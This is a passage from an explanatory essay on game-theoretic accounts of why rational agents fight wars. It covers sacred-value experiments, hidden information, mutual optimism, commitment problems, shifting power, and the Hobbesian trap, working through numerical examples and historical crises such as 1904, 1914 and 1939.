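These preferences can be consistent. The argument for the lottery assumed that its outcomes differ from the war's only in the destruction, but for someone who minds having agreed to a lottery, losing a shrine that way also differs from losing it in a war. Baliga and Sjöström accept that war is efficient when there is no middle ground both sides can tolerate. In this example, a more destructive war would make a settlement possible again. If fighting cost each side $30 instead of $20, it would be worth only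 $20 to each, and both would prefer the even split despite the offence.

### Offers that backfire

A large enough payment would make up for the offence if it were like a fixed loss of $25. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether payments help with people who hold an issue sacred. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All three groups opposed the compromises in the survey. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they also said that their people should never make such a trade, however great the benefit. Moral absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

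Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. In one experiment with the settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank, with two states and no return of Palestinian refugees to Israel. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. The third had no such payment, but the Palestinians gave up any claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

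The money made people who were not absolutists less angry and less inclined to support violence against the deal, as bargaining theory would predict. It made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. The same thing happened in the experiments with Palestinians. Some versions offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and this backfired too. That is a particular problem for a theory in which a deal is attractive mainly because it avoids the losses from fighting.

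Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on the absolutists. When Israel made a concession over something it held sacred, the students' odds of feeling intense anger and disgust fell by about half. The refugees' odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack also fell by about half. Among the settlers, intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of its level under the basic deal. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so they probably did not work by making the other side look more trustworthy.

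The reaction to money can be rational, although Ginges and colleagues call it irrational. An agent who thinks it shameful to sell land can consistently prefer giving it up for nothing to giving it up for a billion dollars, because only the second is a sale. On this reading, the added offence outweighs the value of the payment. The experiments do not show that a symbolic concession would have been enough for a settlement. The deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence, but someone who is less furious about a deal may still reject it. A settler might also see practical value in the Palestinians' concession, since the Palestinians could not later use an abandoned claim to demand more.

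Later work has drawn similar lessons. *What Sustains Wars* warns that paying off the most committed fighters could backfire, though it allows that these fighters may also weigh costs and benefits when competing for power and resources. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which drew on interviews with leaders and surveys of the public, suggests that negotiators can overcome some of these barriers to settlement by reframing the issues.

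Symbolic concessions may cost little money, but each side may want the other to make one first. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and spokesman for the Palestinian government, told the researchers that Israel should apologise for "our tragedy in 1948", and that the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli Air Force general, said that once Israelis felt Hamas had recognised their right to exist as a Jewish state, "then we can deal".

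## How does hidden information lead rational agents to fight?

Two agents who would both welcome a compromise can still fight if one of them has private information about its strength or willingness to fight. The other then has to guess how much it can ask for, and if it asks for too much, the two may go to war.

### A better deal or a safer one

A and B again dispute $100, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting costs A $20, so A expects $30 from a fight. B's cost is either $5 or $35, and only B knows which. A low-cost B expects $45 from a fight, and a high-cost B expects $15. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight over. If B is indifferent, it accepts.

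If A demands $55, B accepts the remaining $45 whether its cost is high or low. If A demands $85, a high-cost B accepts the remaining $15, but a low-cost B fights. A has no reason to demand anything in between, because a low-cost B would reject it and a high-cost B would accept a demand for $85.

Let *h* be the probability, in A's view, that B's cost is high. The bolder demand is worth

*h* × $85 + (1 − *h*) × $30 = $30 + *h* × $55

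to A, which is more than the safe $55 if *h* is above 5/11. At *h* = 60 percent, A expects $63 from demanding $85, so it does better to accept a 40 percent chance of war. If B's cost turns out to be low, they fight, although both would have preferred an even split. A has not made a mistake. It took a gamble that was worth taking given what it knew, and lost.

A is more cautious when war would cost it more. If A's cost were $40, *h* would have to exceed 60 percent before the bolder demand was worthwhile. Fearon proved more generally that when B's cost can lie anywhere in a range, A's best demand always carries some risk of war, as long as A's own cost is small enough. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the balance of power does not affect this risk when A can issue an ultimatum. If A's chance of winning rose to 60 percent, the two demands and A's value for war would each rise by $10, and the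 threshold would still be 5/11.

They also show that no other way of bargaining would give A more, given that B can lie. Under the safe demand, a high-cost B gets $30 more than it would have settled for. A can avoid paying the extra $30 only by demanding so much that a low-cost B would fight.

### Why B cannot simply say which it is

B could tell A its cost before A makes a demand. But suppose A believed any B that claimed a low cost, and asked it for only $55. A high-cost B would then make the same claim, because it would get $45 instead of $15, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved that, unless A picks its demand at random, it will demand the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war will be the same as if B had said nothing.

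Fearon sees this problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight, because Russia had a reason to make them whether or not it would fight.

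An agent may also want to seem less willing to fight than it is. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans, partly so that the British public would not see Germany as the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

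Talk can do more when both sides want to match what the other does. Suppose striking first brings an advantage, so that most players would attack only if they expected an attack. These players want to know what the other side is planning, not just make it yield. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players most averse to war can reassure each other with friendly messages, provided that few players would attack whatever they expected.

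### Hidden willingness to fight

In the example, A and B agree on the odds, and A is unsure only about B's cost of fighting. An even split would give A more than the $30 it expects from war, and B more than the $45 it could expect at most. Unless a side likes risk, it would rather take a share equal to its chance of winning than fight, whatever its cost. Both sides would therefore accept this division if an arbitrator proposed it and the only alternative was to fight.

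Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found that if the costs of war can be as low as zero, any procedure that always keeps the peace must give each side an expected share equal to its chance of winning, however willing that side is to fight. If a side got more when it was more determined, it could act the same way when it was less determined, without risking war. An agent can therefore gain from its determination only where there is some risk of war.

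The sides may not use a peaceful procedure even if one exists. With *h* at 60 percent, A expects $63 from its ultimatum and would get only $50 from arbitration. If A can issue an ultimatum, for example by occupying the disputed land and daring B to respond, it has no reason to call in an arbitrator.

### Hidden strength

When the sides are uncertain about strength, there may be no procedure that can guarantee peace. Suppose a fight over the $100 costs each side $10. B is either strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 20 percent chance. B knows which it is, while A thinks the two are equally likely. Now imagine a procedure that never leads to war:

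1. A strong B expects $70 from fighting, so the procedure must give it at least $70.
2. A weak B can say and do whatever a strong B would. Since the procedure never leads to war, this is safe, so a weak B must also get at least $70.
3. That leaves A with at most $30.
4. A has a 50 percent chance of winning overall, so it expects $40 from attacking straight away, and would rather do that than accept $30.

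So there is no such procedure. The argument doesn't work if only the damage B would suffer from fighting is hidden, because every kind of B then has the same chance of winning and would accept a share equal to that chance.

Fey and Ramsay's general result covers uncertainty on both sides. It adds up the chances of winning that the strongest possible A and the strongest possible B would each expect. Here these are 50 and 80 percent, which add up to 30 points more than 100. Some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if the two sides' costs of fighting add up to at least this excess, which is $30 in a dispute over $100. For example, if each side's cost were $15, a strong B would accept $65 and A would accept the other $35, so they could agree on that split without finding out how strong B was. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) states the condition another way, as a requirement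 that the prize be large enough to give the strongest possible version of each side what it expects from war.

Fey and Ramsay use a theorem called the revelation principle to cover every possible negotiating procedure. In theory, a negotiation can be replaced by a machine to which each side privately reports its strength. The machine then negotiates for both sides exactly as they would have done at the strengths they reported. If their original strategies were in equilibrium, neither side gains by lying to the machine. Fey and Ramsay therefore only had to show that no machine can both give the two sides a reason to be honest and always avoid war.

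The theorem assumes that either side can reject a settlement and fight, that neither can prove how strong it is, and that each side's strength is independent of the other's. It also assumes that nobody adds to the prize. In the example, an outsider could keep the peace by contributing $10, so that B got $70 and A got $40. Fey and Ramsay warn that when war costs little, the subsidy needed to prevent it can be nearly as large as the prize.

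Even when no procedure can guarantee peace, a good one can make war less likely. Baliga and Sjöström give a formula for the lowest possible risk of war, which is 25 percent in this example. One procedure that achieves it gives $40 to a B that says it is weak. If B says it is strong, a coin toss decides whether it gets $70 or has to fight. The risk of having to fight removes a weak B's incentive to lie, because the average of $70 and the $10 it expects from a fight is $40. A expects $40 overall, the same as from attacking straight away.

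In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a similar result about trade. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know privately what a painting is worth to them, and either might value it more. The seller has a reason to exaggerate its value and the buyer to understate it. Without a subsidy, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the painting more. Fey and Ramsay point out that a costly war is different, because both sides know that some deal would be better for them than fighting. If traders knew that a sale would benefit them both, there would be a way to ensure that they always traded. But when the strength of the two sides in a war is hidden, knowing that a deal would benefit both may not be enough to guarantee peace.

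### Can rational agents both expect to win?

In the example, A gives itself a 50 percent chance of winning and a strong B gives itself 80 percent, so at least one of them is too hopeful. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon cites the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, in which Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew more about its own largely untested army than Russia did.

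Harsanyi held that rational agents disagree because they have different information. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational agents who start with the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". Their estimates must match once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This is because each agent's estimate is evidence that the other should take into account.

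Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Alice might plan to play with a 4 or more. But Bob would reason the same way, so if he is willing to play, he must have at least a 4. With a 4, Alice can then at best tie, so she should refuse, and so should Bob. If both play only with a 5 or 6, a player with a 5 can at best tie and should refuse too. That leaves only 6s, which would always tie, and neither player would pay a fee to tie, so they never play.

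Fey and Ramsay proved that the same is true of war if the two sides start with the same beliefs, both know when war is about to begin, and either can choose a settlement instead. An opponent's willingness to fight is a sign that it is strong. Across all the situations in which both would fight, their average chances of winning add up to 100 percent, so they cannot both gain from fighting once the costs are included.

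Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that this lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In most crises, a side can avoid war only by offering terms that the other will accept. In the example with a strong or weak B, A could always avoid war by offering $70 and keeping $30, but it does better to offer $10, which only a weak B will accept. A then gets $90 if B is weak and expects $10 from a fight if B is strong, for an average of $50. In their version of this model, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic, meaning that B is strong and A is confident enough that B is weak to make the low offer.

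This definition of optimism is broad, because A would make the low offer even if it thought there was a 70 percent chance that B was strong, and so gave itself only a 38 percent chance of winning. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay replied that when either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

Much of this dispute is about words, since Fey and Ramsay accept that private information can help to cause war. The more important disagreement is about what happens when B refuses A's offer. A learns from the refusal that B is strong, and A would now like to offer more, but the ultimatum model doesn't allow a second offer. The model has this restriction because if B expected a better offer whenever it refused, a weak B would refuse too.

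Different starting beliefs can change the outcome of the dice game. Suppose Alice and Bob must decide before either die is rolled, and each has always believed their own die is luckier. Alice can see that Bob is willing to play, but she thinks this is only because he is wrong about the dice, so she has no reason to change her mind. Both may play, even though each knows what the other thinks. Some differences in beliefs still don't lead to war, however. Fey and Ramsay extended their result to leaders who ignore bad news, and showed that such reasoning errors are equivalent to certain differences in starting beliefs.

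It can be hard to tell whether leaders disagree because they have private information or because they simply hold different opinions. Before the First World War, British leaders expected to win because of their country's wealth, and German leaders because of superior technology and strategy. Baliga and Sjöström show that these expectations fit a model in which each side has private evidence about which of these factors matters more, though they also look like a plain difference of opinion. Fearon suspects that leaders often disagree because war is too complex for them to reason about perfectly. If private information about strength were the main cause, leaders should become less confident when a rival stands firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this in the records of any international crisis.

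### Signals that carry a risk

B can convince A that it has little to lose from war only by doing something that a B with more to lose would not copy. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that leaders would suffer politically for breaking.

When B's cost is either $5 or $35, B could not convince A that its cost is low by wasting money. A would leave B $45 if it believed this, but a low-cost B can already expect $45 from fighting. A low-cost B would therefore pay nothing to convince A, while a high-cost B would pay up to $30.

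B can signal that its cost of war is low by risking a war, because a high-cost B has more to lose from a fight. Suppose A is willing to leave $30 to a B that admits to a high cost and $45 to a B that mobilises its troops, and mobilising has a 50 percent chance of starting a war by accident. A high-cost B expects $15 from war, so mobilising would give it $30 on average, the same as admitting its cost. A low-cost B loses nothing by mobilising, since it expects $45 whether or not war starts. A can learn B's cost from this signal only because the signal might start a war. Fearon concludes that costly signals don't generally eliminate the risk of war through miscalculation, and may even increase it.

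### What a mediator can add

The two sides have the same incentives to lie to a mediator who has to rely on what they say. Liu considers a mediator determined to prevent war in every case. This mediator can't punish exaggeration by letting the sides fight, so leaders will say whatever gets them the best deal. Liu finds that audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for backing down, do not solve this problem.

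A mediator can sometimes help by revealing less than it has heard. In the procedure with the coin toss, A gets $60 if B says it is weak. But A can infer from this settlement that B is weak, and would then expect $70 from attacking. The procedure therefore works only if A must accept the settlement after learning what it is, and Fey and Ramsay argue that states usually cannot bind themselves in this way. Baliga and Sjöström describe a solution by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani in which the mediator recommends settlements that partly conceal what each side has said.

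Some mediators also have information of their own. Liu mentions the American official Robert Gates, who mediated between India and Pakistan during the 1990 Kashmir crisis. Gates warned both sides that a war would be harmful and promised to use American spy satellites to check whether they kept their agreements.

### Showing the evidence

Sometimes B can prove how strong it is, for example by letting in weapons inspectors. Suppose B's chance of winning is 80, 50 or 20 percent, with equal probability, and the sides divide the $100 according to what A believes about B's strength. If no B disclosed its strength, A would offer $50. The strongest B would therefore prove its strength and get $80. A would then know that a silent B has a 50 or 20 percent chance and offer it $35, so a B with a 50 percent chance would prove its strength too. Only the weakest B stays silent, so A can infer its strength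 from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. If it is complete, A always knows B's strength, and uncertainty about it no longer gives them a reason to fight.

But evidence of strength may be useful to an enemy. Japan could hardly have convinced Russia that it might win the war of 1904 without revealing its plans, and revealing them would have made winning harder. Baliga and Sjöström mention rebels who cannot reveal who pays for their weapons, because the government would cut off the money. They also note that a country may gain by refusing weapons inspections. If inspectors found few weapons, its enemies might exploit this, and if they found many, peaceful neighbours might feel threatened.

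An opponent who knows the least an agent would accept can also offer it only that much. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that, in situations like this, being able to prove something can leave an agent worse off. This can happen in the dispute where B's cost is $5 or $35. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B's cost is high, A makes the safe demand, and B gets $45 whatever its cost. Suppose instead that B can prove its cost, and A expects a low-cost B to do so. A will then take silence to mean that B's cost is high and demand $85. A low-cost B still gets $45, but a high-cost B gets only $15.

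Agents with hidden information could avoid fighting if they could disclose it on the condition that the other side would not exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) proved in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that, under certain conditions, agents who can commit to this kind of disclosure can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

In the example with a strong or weak B, B could refuse to prove its strength until A commits to dividing the money in proportion to that strength. A strong B would then get $80 and a weak B $20, in each case $10 more than B expects from fighting. A would get $50 on average, compared with $40 from attacking straight away. This doesn't contradict Fey and Ramsay's theorem, because B can prove its claim and A cannot back out.

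DiGiovanni and Clifton had in mind computer programs that might read each other's code to check each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that agents may make commitments in incompatible ways. Governments have no code to read, so in 1904 Japan would have had to show Russia its war plan and then rely on Russia's promise not to use it.

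## Why do deals fail when promises cannot be enforced?

Japan could not have relied on Russia's promise in 1904 because nobody could have made Russia keep it. Unenforceable promises can also cause a war when neither side has hidden information, and some wars are hard to explain any other way. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, points out that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, although after a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength and determination well. Hidden information is also a poor explanation for Britain's path to war in 1939. In the ultimatum game, a side that knows the least its opponent will accept always prefers to concede that much. But as Powell reads the events, Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted.

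Suppose A and B know everything about each other, but neither can bind itself to keep a promise. They have a commitment problem if a deal they both prefer to fighting fails because one of them would break it.

### A rival that is growing stronger

A and B dispute an oilfield that earns $100 a year. If they fight, the winner keeps the field for good, but the war permanently reduces its earnings to $80 a year. B's chance of winning is 30 percent this year and will be 80 percent from next year on.

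If A attacks now, it can expect 70 percent of $80, or $56 a year, and B can expect $24. Both would therefore prefer a lasting deal that gave A $60 a year and B $40. But next year B could expect $64 a year from a war, so it would no longer settle for $40. B may sincerely want to promise A the $60, but A can foresee that B will have a reason to break the promise.

From next year on, A can count on at most $36 a year, which is what remains after B's $64. To compensate, B can offer A the whole $100 this year. Compared with attacking, accepting would gain A $44 this year and lose it $20 in every later year. A would be behind by the third later year, so if it cares enough about the long run, it attacks now. This is a preventive war, which a side starts to prevent a lasting shift in power.

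If B's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, B could expect $40 a year from a later war, so A could keep up to $60. A split of $58 for A and $42 for B would then last, because neither side could gain by fighting this year or later.

### Powell's condition

Powell derived a general condition for this kind of failure. Suppose the benefits are worth 1 in each period, and each side values a benefit next period at a fraction *δ* of the same benefit now. The whole stream of benefits is then worth *V* = 1/(1 − *δ*). *M*A(*t*) and *M*B(*t*) are the payoffs that sides A and B can expect from fighting in period *t*.

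1. From the next period on, B will never accept less than *M*B(*t* + 1), because it could fight instead. The most it can credibly leave A is *V* − *M*B(*t* + 1).
2. B can also give A everything there is today, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *δ*[*V* − *M*B(*t* + 1)] to A. Since 1 + *δV* = *V*, this equals *V* − *δM*B(*t* + 1).
3. A fights if *M*A(*t*) is larger than that. Subtracting *M*B(*t*) from both sides and rearranging gives

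*δM*B(*t* + 1) − *M*B(*t*) > *V* − [*M*A(*t*) + *M*B(*t*)]

The left side is the growth in B's power from one period to the next, and the right side is the surplus the two save by not fighting. When the growth exceeds the surplus, no way of bargaining can prevent a fight.

In the oilfield example, B wins with probability *p* now and *p* + *D* later, and war destroys a share *d* of the benefits. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*)*V* to B now and (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*)*V* later, and it is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*V* to A now. Put these into the condition, divide by *V*, and let *δ* approach 1, so that both sides are very patient. The condition becomes

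*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*

With *d* = 0.2, the right side is 0.2. A shift of 0.5 makes the left side 0.4, so there is war. A shift of 0.2 makes the left side only 0.16, so the condition does not hold. The dividing line is a shift of 0.25. B's present chance of winning, *p*, no longer appears in the condition, so for patient sides it doesn't matter which is stronger today.

A deal can survive a larger shift in power when the sides are less patient, because today's payment matters more to them. In the first oilfield example, this year's $100 would stop A attacking if A valued each year at less than about 69 percent of the year before. If B took ten years to gain the same strength, it could hand over its income in each of those years, and that threshold would rise to about 96 percent. But if A were almost perfectly patient, it would care only about how strong B eventually became, so a slower rise would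 not reassure it.

### Where large shifts come from

Powell admits that the condition seems to require "a very large shift", and that this may look implausible. A declining side can often spend more on weapons to offset part of its decline. A third party could cause a sudden change by switching its support from one side to the other.

A peace agreement can also cause the shift in power. Baliga and Sjöström note that rebels who settle with a government usually have to disarm. The government may offer them a generous share of the country's future revenue, but once they have given up their weapons, it has much less reason to pay. Constitutional protections for minorities may help where independent courts enforce them, though a later government can overturn them. Partition would let the rebels keep their weapons, but each side would have to pay for its own army.

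Power can also shift within one of the sides. In Powell's model, a ruling faction goes to war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose country A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war over $100, and the war would destroy a fifth of the money. Country B would concede up to $84 to avoid it. Whichever faction rules country A keeps 80 percent of what the country gets and gives the other faction 20 percent to prevent a coup. The ruling faction has a 40 percent chance of staying in power if there is peace and a 90 percent chance after a victory. It can expect about $37 from accepting the $84 and about $47 from war. If country A were a single agent, it would take the $84, because it can expect only $64 from war. Both factions would also do better with the deal than with war if the rival faction could make a binding promise to share the $84 fairly after taking power.

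### Making the promise good

A guarantor who could punish B for breaking its word would solve the oilfield problem. B would gain $24 a year by breaking its promise to live on $40, so the guarantor would have to threaten it with a larger loss. The threat also has to be credible. If punishing B is expensive, A has to consider whether the guarantor would do it once B had become strong.

An outsider could instead give or lend B money to pass on to A. Powell mentions that foreign aid and access to capital markets could increase what the rising side can offer now. But as Baliga and Sjöström point out, if B cannot make binding long-term promises to A, it may not be able to make them to a lender either.

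*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) describes another remedy, in which the rising side keeps the prize small until the danger of attack has passed. Suppose the oilfield earns only $50 a year until B builds a pipeline, and that nobody would ever build it after a war. Attacking now would give A 70 percent of $40, or $28 a year. If A waits, B can build the pipeline next year, after its power has grown, and still leave A up to $36 a year out of $100. A no longer has to attack, but the year's delay in building the pipeline has lost the two sides $50.

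Liu and Wen had in mind trade barriers, which they suggest helped restrain the United States from a trade war with China before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The delay protects B only if war would prevent the later gains, or at least make them much less likely. If A could conquer the field and build the pipeline itself, the delay would not protect B.

### Concessions that invite further demands

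In the cases so far, B's power grew regardless of what A did. But when the disputed prize is a source of power, a concession by A can make B stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back for more.

Suppose A holds $90 of a disputed $100 and B holds $10. If they fight, the winner takes the full $100, and each side pays $10 for the war. B's chance of winning is 50 percent plus 0.4 points for each dollar it holds. That is 54 percent now, so B expects $44 from a war. If A raised B's share to $44, B's chance of winning would rise to almost 68 percent, and B would still want to fight because it could expect about $58. B's share matches what it expects from a war only when it reaches about $67. But A expects $36 from fighting at once, so it will not let B have more than $64. No concession is both large enough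 to satisfy B and small enough for A to accept, so they fight.

If B had held $20 at the start, A would have been weaker and willing to let B have up to $68, so they could have settled. Appeasement is most likely to be self-defeating when the existing division strongly favours one side and a little more wealth brings a lot more power.

A can sometimes escape the trap by conceding gradually. Suppose the prize pays $100 a year, each side values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, and a war costs each side $100, a tenth of the prize's total value. Suppose also that B can promise peace for one year at a time. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe, A raises B's yearly share from $10 to about $17, then $24, then $29, continuing towards $67. B keeps the peace each year because it expects another increase the next year and because the latest one has not yet made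 it stronger in a fight. Gradual concessions also work without any promise if B needs a year to turn new wealth into weapons.

Giving up territory in small slices doesn't help if one slice contains a mountain pass that decides the war. Powell gives the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in 1938 as examples of territory that was a source of military power. He finds that if both sides are patient and the side making the concession also sets the terms, that side fights rather than give up such a place when doing so would raise the rival's chance of winning by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth of the benefits (*d* = 0.2), this threshold is the same 25 percentage points as before.

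### When waiting gives away the first strike

A side can also lose power by continuing to negotiate. Suppose two evenly matched sides are in a dispute over $100, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and whichever side attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each side could expect $52 from attacking first, and no split of $100 gives both that much. An even split would be better for both than a war with even odds, which is worth $40 to each, but a side that keeps negotiating gives the other the chance to attack first.

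If striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning by *f* and lowers the defender's by the same amount, no split is safe when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. Here *f* is 0.15, so the condition is met, with 0.24 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Powell points out that this is the same as the earlier condition, since 2*f* is the amount of power that shifts to the other side when one side declines to attack. If *f* were 0.1, each side could expect only $48 from attacking, and the even split would hold.

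A pre-emptive war is fought to get ahead of an immediate attack, and a preventive war to stop a slower change. Anything that makes surprise less useful, such as defences that can survive a first strike, reduces *f* and so removes the reason for a pre-emptive war.

### The Hobbesian trap

Even a small first-strike advantage can be dangerous if each side is unsure what the other wants. In the simplest version of the model in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011), two players simultaneously choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, both get $0. A player that stays peaceful and is attacked loses, say, $120. A player that attacks pays a cost that only it knows, and gains $10 if the other player stayed peaceful. The table gives A's payoffs for two possible costs.

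| | B stays peaceful | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays peaceful | $0 | −$120 |
| A attacks, and attacking costs it $30 | −$20 | −$30 |
| A attacks, and attacking costs it $5 | $5 | −$5 |

If attacking costs A $5, A does better by attacking no matter what B does. If it costs A $30, A wants to match B's choice, and would much prefer that both stay peaceful than that both attack.

Now suppose each player's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Only players with costs below $10 are set on attacking, so nine players in ten want peace if they can have it. But all of them attack:

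1. A player whose cost is $15 knows that there is at least a 10 percent chance of facing someone set on attacking. Staying peaceful would lose it $12 on average, even if everyone else were peaceful. Attacking would lose it only $6, because it would pay $15 and have a 90 percent chance of gaining $10. So it attacks, and so does every player with a cost below $21.
2. The chance of facing an attacker is therefore at least 21 percent. That is enough to make players with costs up to about $33 attack.
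3. The limit then rises to $46, $61, $77 and $95, and the next step takes in everyone.

If the gain from attacking a peaceful player were only $1, just one player in a hundred would attack regardless of what the other player did. Fear would take more steps to spread, but it would still lead everyone to attack. It stops spreading only if some players are so averse to attacking that they would rather be attacked. For example, if the gain were back at $10 but the loss from being attacked were $60 instead of $120, players whose cost of attacking was above $60 would never attack. Fear would then spread only to players with costs up to $20, so one player in five would attack, half of them out of fear.

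The chain starts with players who really are set on attacking. If everyone knew that there were none, peace and war would both be equilibria, so rational players could still end up at war but would not have to. Fearon notes that Thomas Schelling thought a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" might undermine peace, and that Powell denied this could happen between rational opponents. It can happen in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because no player can be certain what kind of opponent it faces.

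### Was Hobbes describing a prisoner's dilemma?

Baliga and Sjöström think that Hobbes's "war of every man against every man" is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, though it can look like one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by attacking, whatever the others do. Two players whose cost of attacking is $5 are in this position, so both attack and lose $5, though both would have preferred peace. Hobbes, by contrast, held that reason tells people to seek peace as far as they have hope of obtaining it, and to use the advantages of war only when they cannot. He also wrote that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, people would have to suspect everyone "because we cannot distinguish them".

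This is closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag, but only if the other will too. When attacking costs each player $30, they are in the same position, and the game has one equilibrium in which both stay peaceful and another in which both attack.

The difference affects what could bring peace. In a prisoner's dilemma, learning that Rose will give up her cap doesn't help, because Bill would still keep his. The players need someone to enforce an agreement, or some later reward for keeping it. In a stag hunt, each side needs only good enough evidence that the other will stay peaceful. Hobbes's account has room for both games, since some of the people in it enjoy conquest. On this reading, a sovereign is useful mainly because it lets the many who want peace stop fearing the few who don't.

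### Ways out of the trap

A player can offer such evidence by leaving itself unable to attack. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model by Andrew Kydd in which players first decide whether to mobilise, everyone can see the decision, and only those who have mobilised can attack. With the payoffs above and a loss of $120 from being attacked, a player that does not mobilise faces an average loss of $12, because only the one player in ten that is determined to attack would attack it. In equilibrium, players with costs above about $35 do not mobilise, and the chance of war falls from 100 percent to about 25 percent. War still occurs when a determined attacker meets a player that has not mobilised, or when two players both mobilise and attack out of fear of each other.

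Friendly messages can also reassure players who want peace. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, the most aggressive and the most peaceful players send friendly messages, and those in between send tough ones. Two players that exchange tough messages then leave each other alone, because each has learned that the other is not set on attacking. Two that exchange friendly messages know that neither is in the middle group, and without that group the fear cannot spread step by step from the aggressive players to the peaceful ones.

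Third parties can use the same process to cause a war. In another version of the model, an extremist who wants A to attack makes a public provocation when A is the kind of player who might attack out of fear. B sees the provocation and becomes more likely to attack, which makes A more likely to attack too. Both know what the extremist wants, but neither can safely ignore the provocation while the other reacts to it.

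It is harder to tell whether fear of this kind caused any particular war. In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise, so Russia's mobilisation led Germany to attack France despite Russian assurances. That looks like a pre-emptive war, but the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted to expand anyway. If he was right, Germany was closer to a player that would have attacked whatever it expected the other side to do.

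### An armed peace that costs more than war

Two sides can deter each other completely and still prefer to fight, if deterrence is expensive enough. Suppose A and B each have an income of $50 a year and must each spend $15 of it on weapons to stop the other attacking, which leaves them with $35 each. A war would destroy a fifth of their joint income, but the winner would have the remaining $80 a year and no longer need weapons. At even odds, each side can expect an average of $40 a year from war, so both prefer it if they are patient enough. If the weapons cost only $8 each, peace would leave each side with $42, and neither would want to fight.

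In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war whenever the two together spend a larger share of their income on defence than war would destroy. A smaller share is enough if a side can improve its odds by arming for an attack. This can happen even when power is not shifting between them. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government", and wondered whether the United States had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

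Cutting weapons to $5 each would leave both sides with $45, but either could then gain by secretly rearming and attacking. They could toss a coin to decide which of them disarms, but the loser would still have its weapons and could fight instead. Any lottery that nobody can enforce has this problem. They need a limit on weapons that each can check. If they reduce their weapons in small, matched steps, and each inspects the other before the next step, cheating never puts the other side far behind.

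Inspecting only one side can make matters worse, because some countries are safer when nobody knows whether they are armed. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, country B does not know whether country A is greedy for B's oil or only afraid of B's weapons. Suppose a greedy A attacks if it thinks the chance that B is armed is below 30 percent, and a fearful A attacks if it thinks the chance is above 60 percent. If B runs a weapons programme with a 40 percent chance of success and hides the result, neither type attacks. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may be why Saddam Hussein was no more open about Iraq's weapons in the late 1990s, when he had no weapons of mass destruction, than in the early 1990s, when he did.

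## Can firm demands cause a fight that neither side wants?

If B could have made a binding promise to leave A its share of the oilfield, A would have had no reason to attack. But an agent that can bind itself to keep the peace can also bind itself to a demand. If two agents separately bind themselves to demands, they can end up in a war that neither wanted.

### The first firm offer

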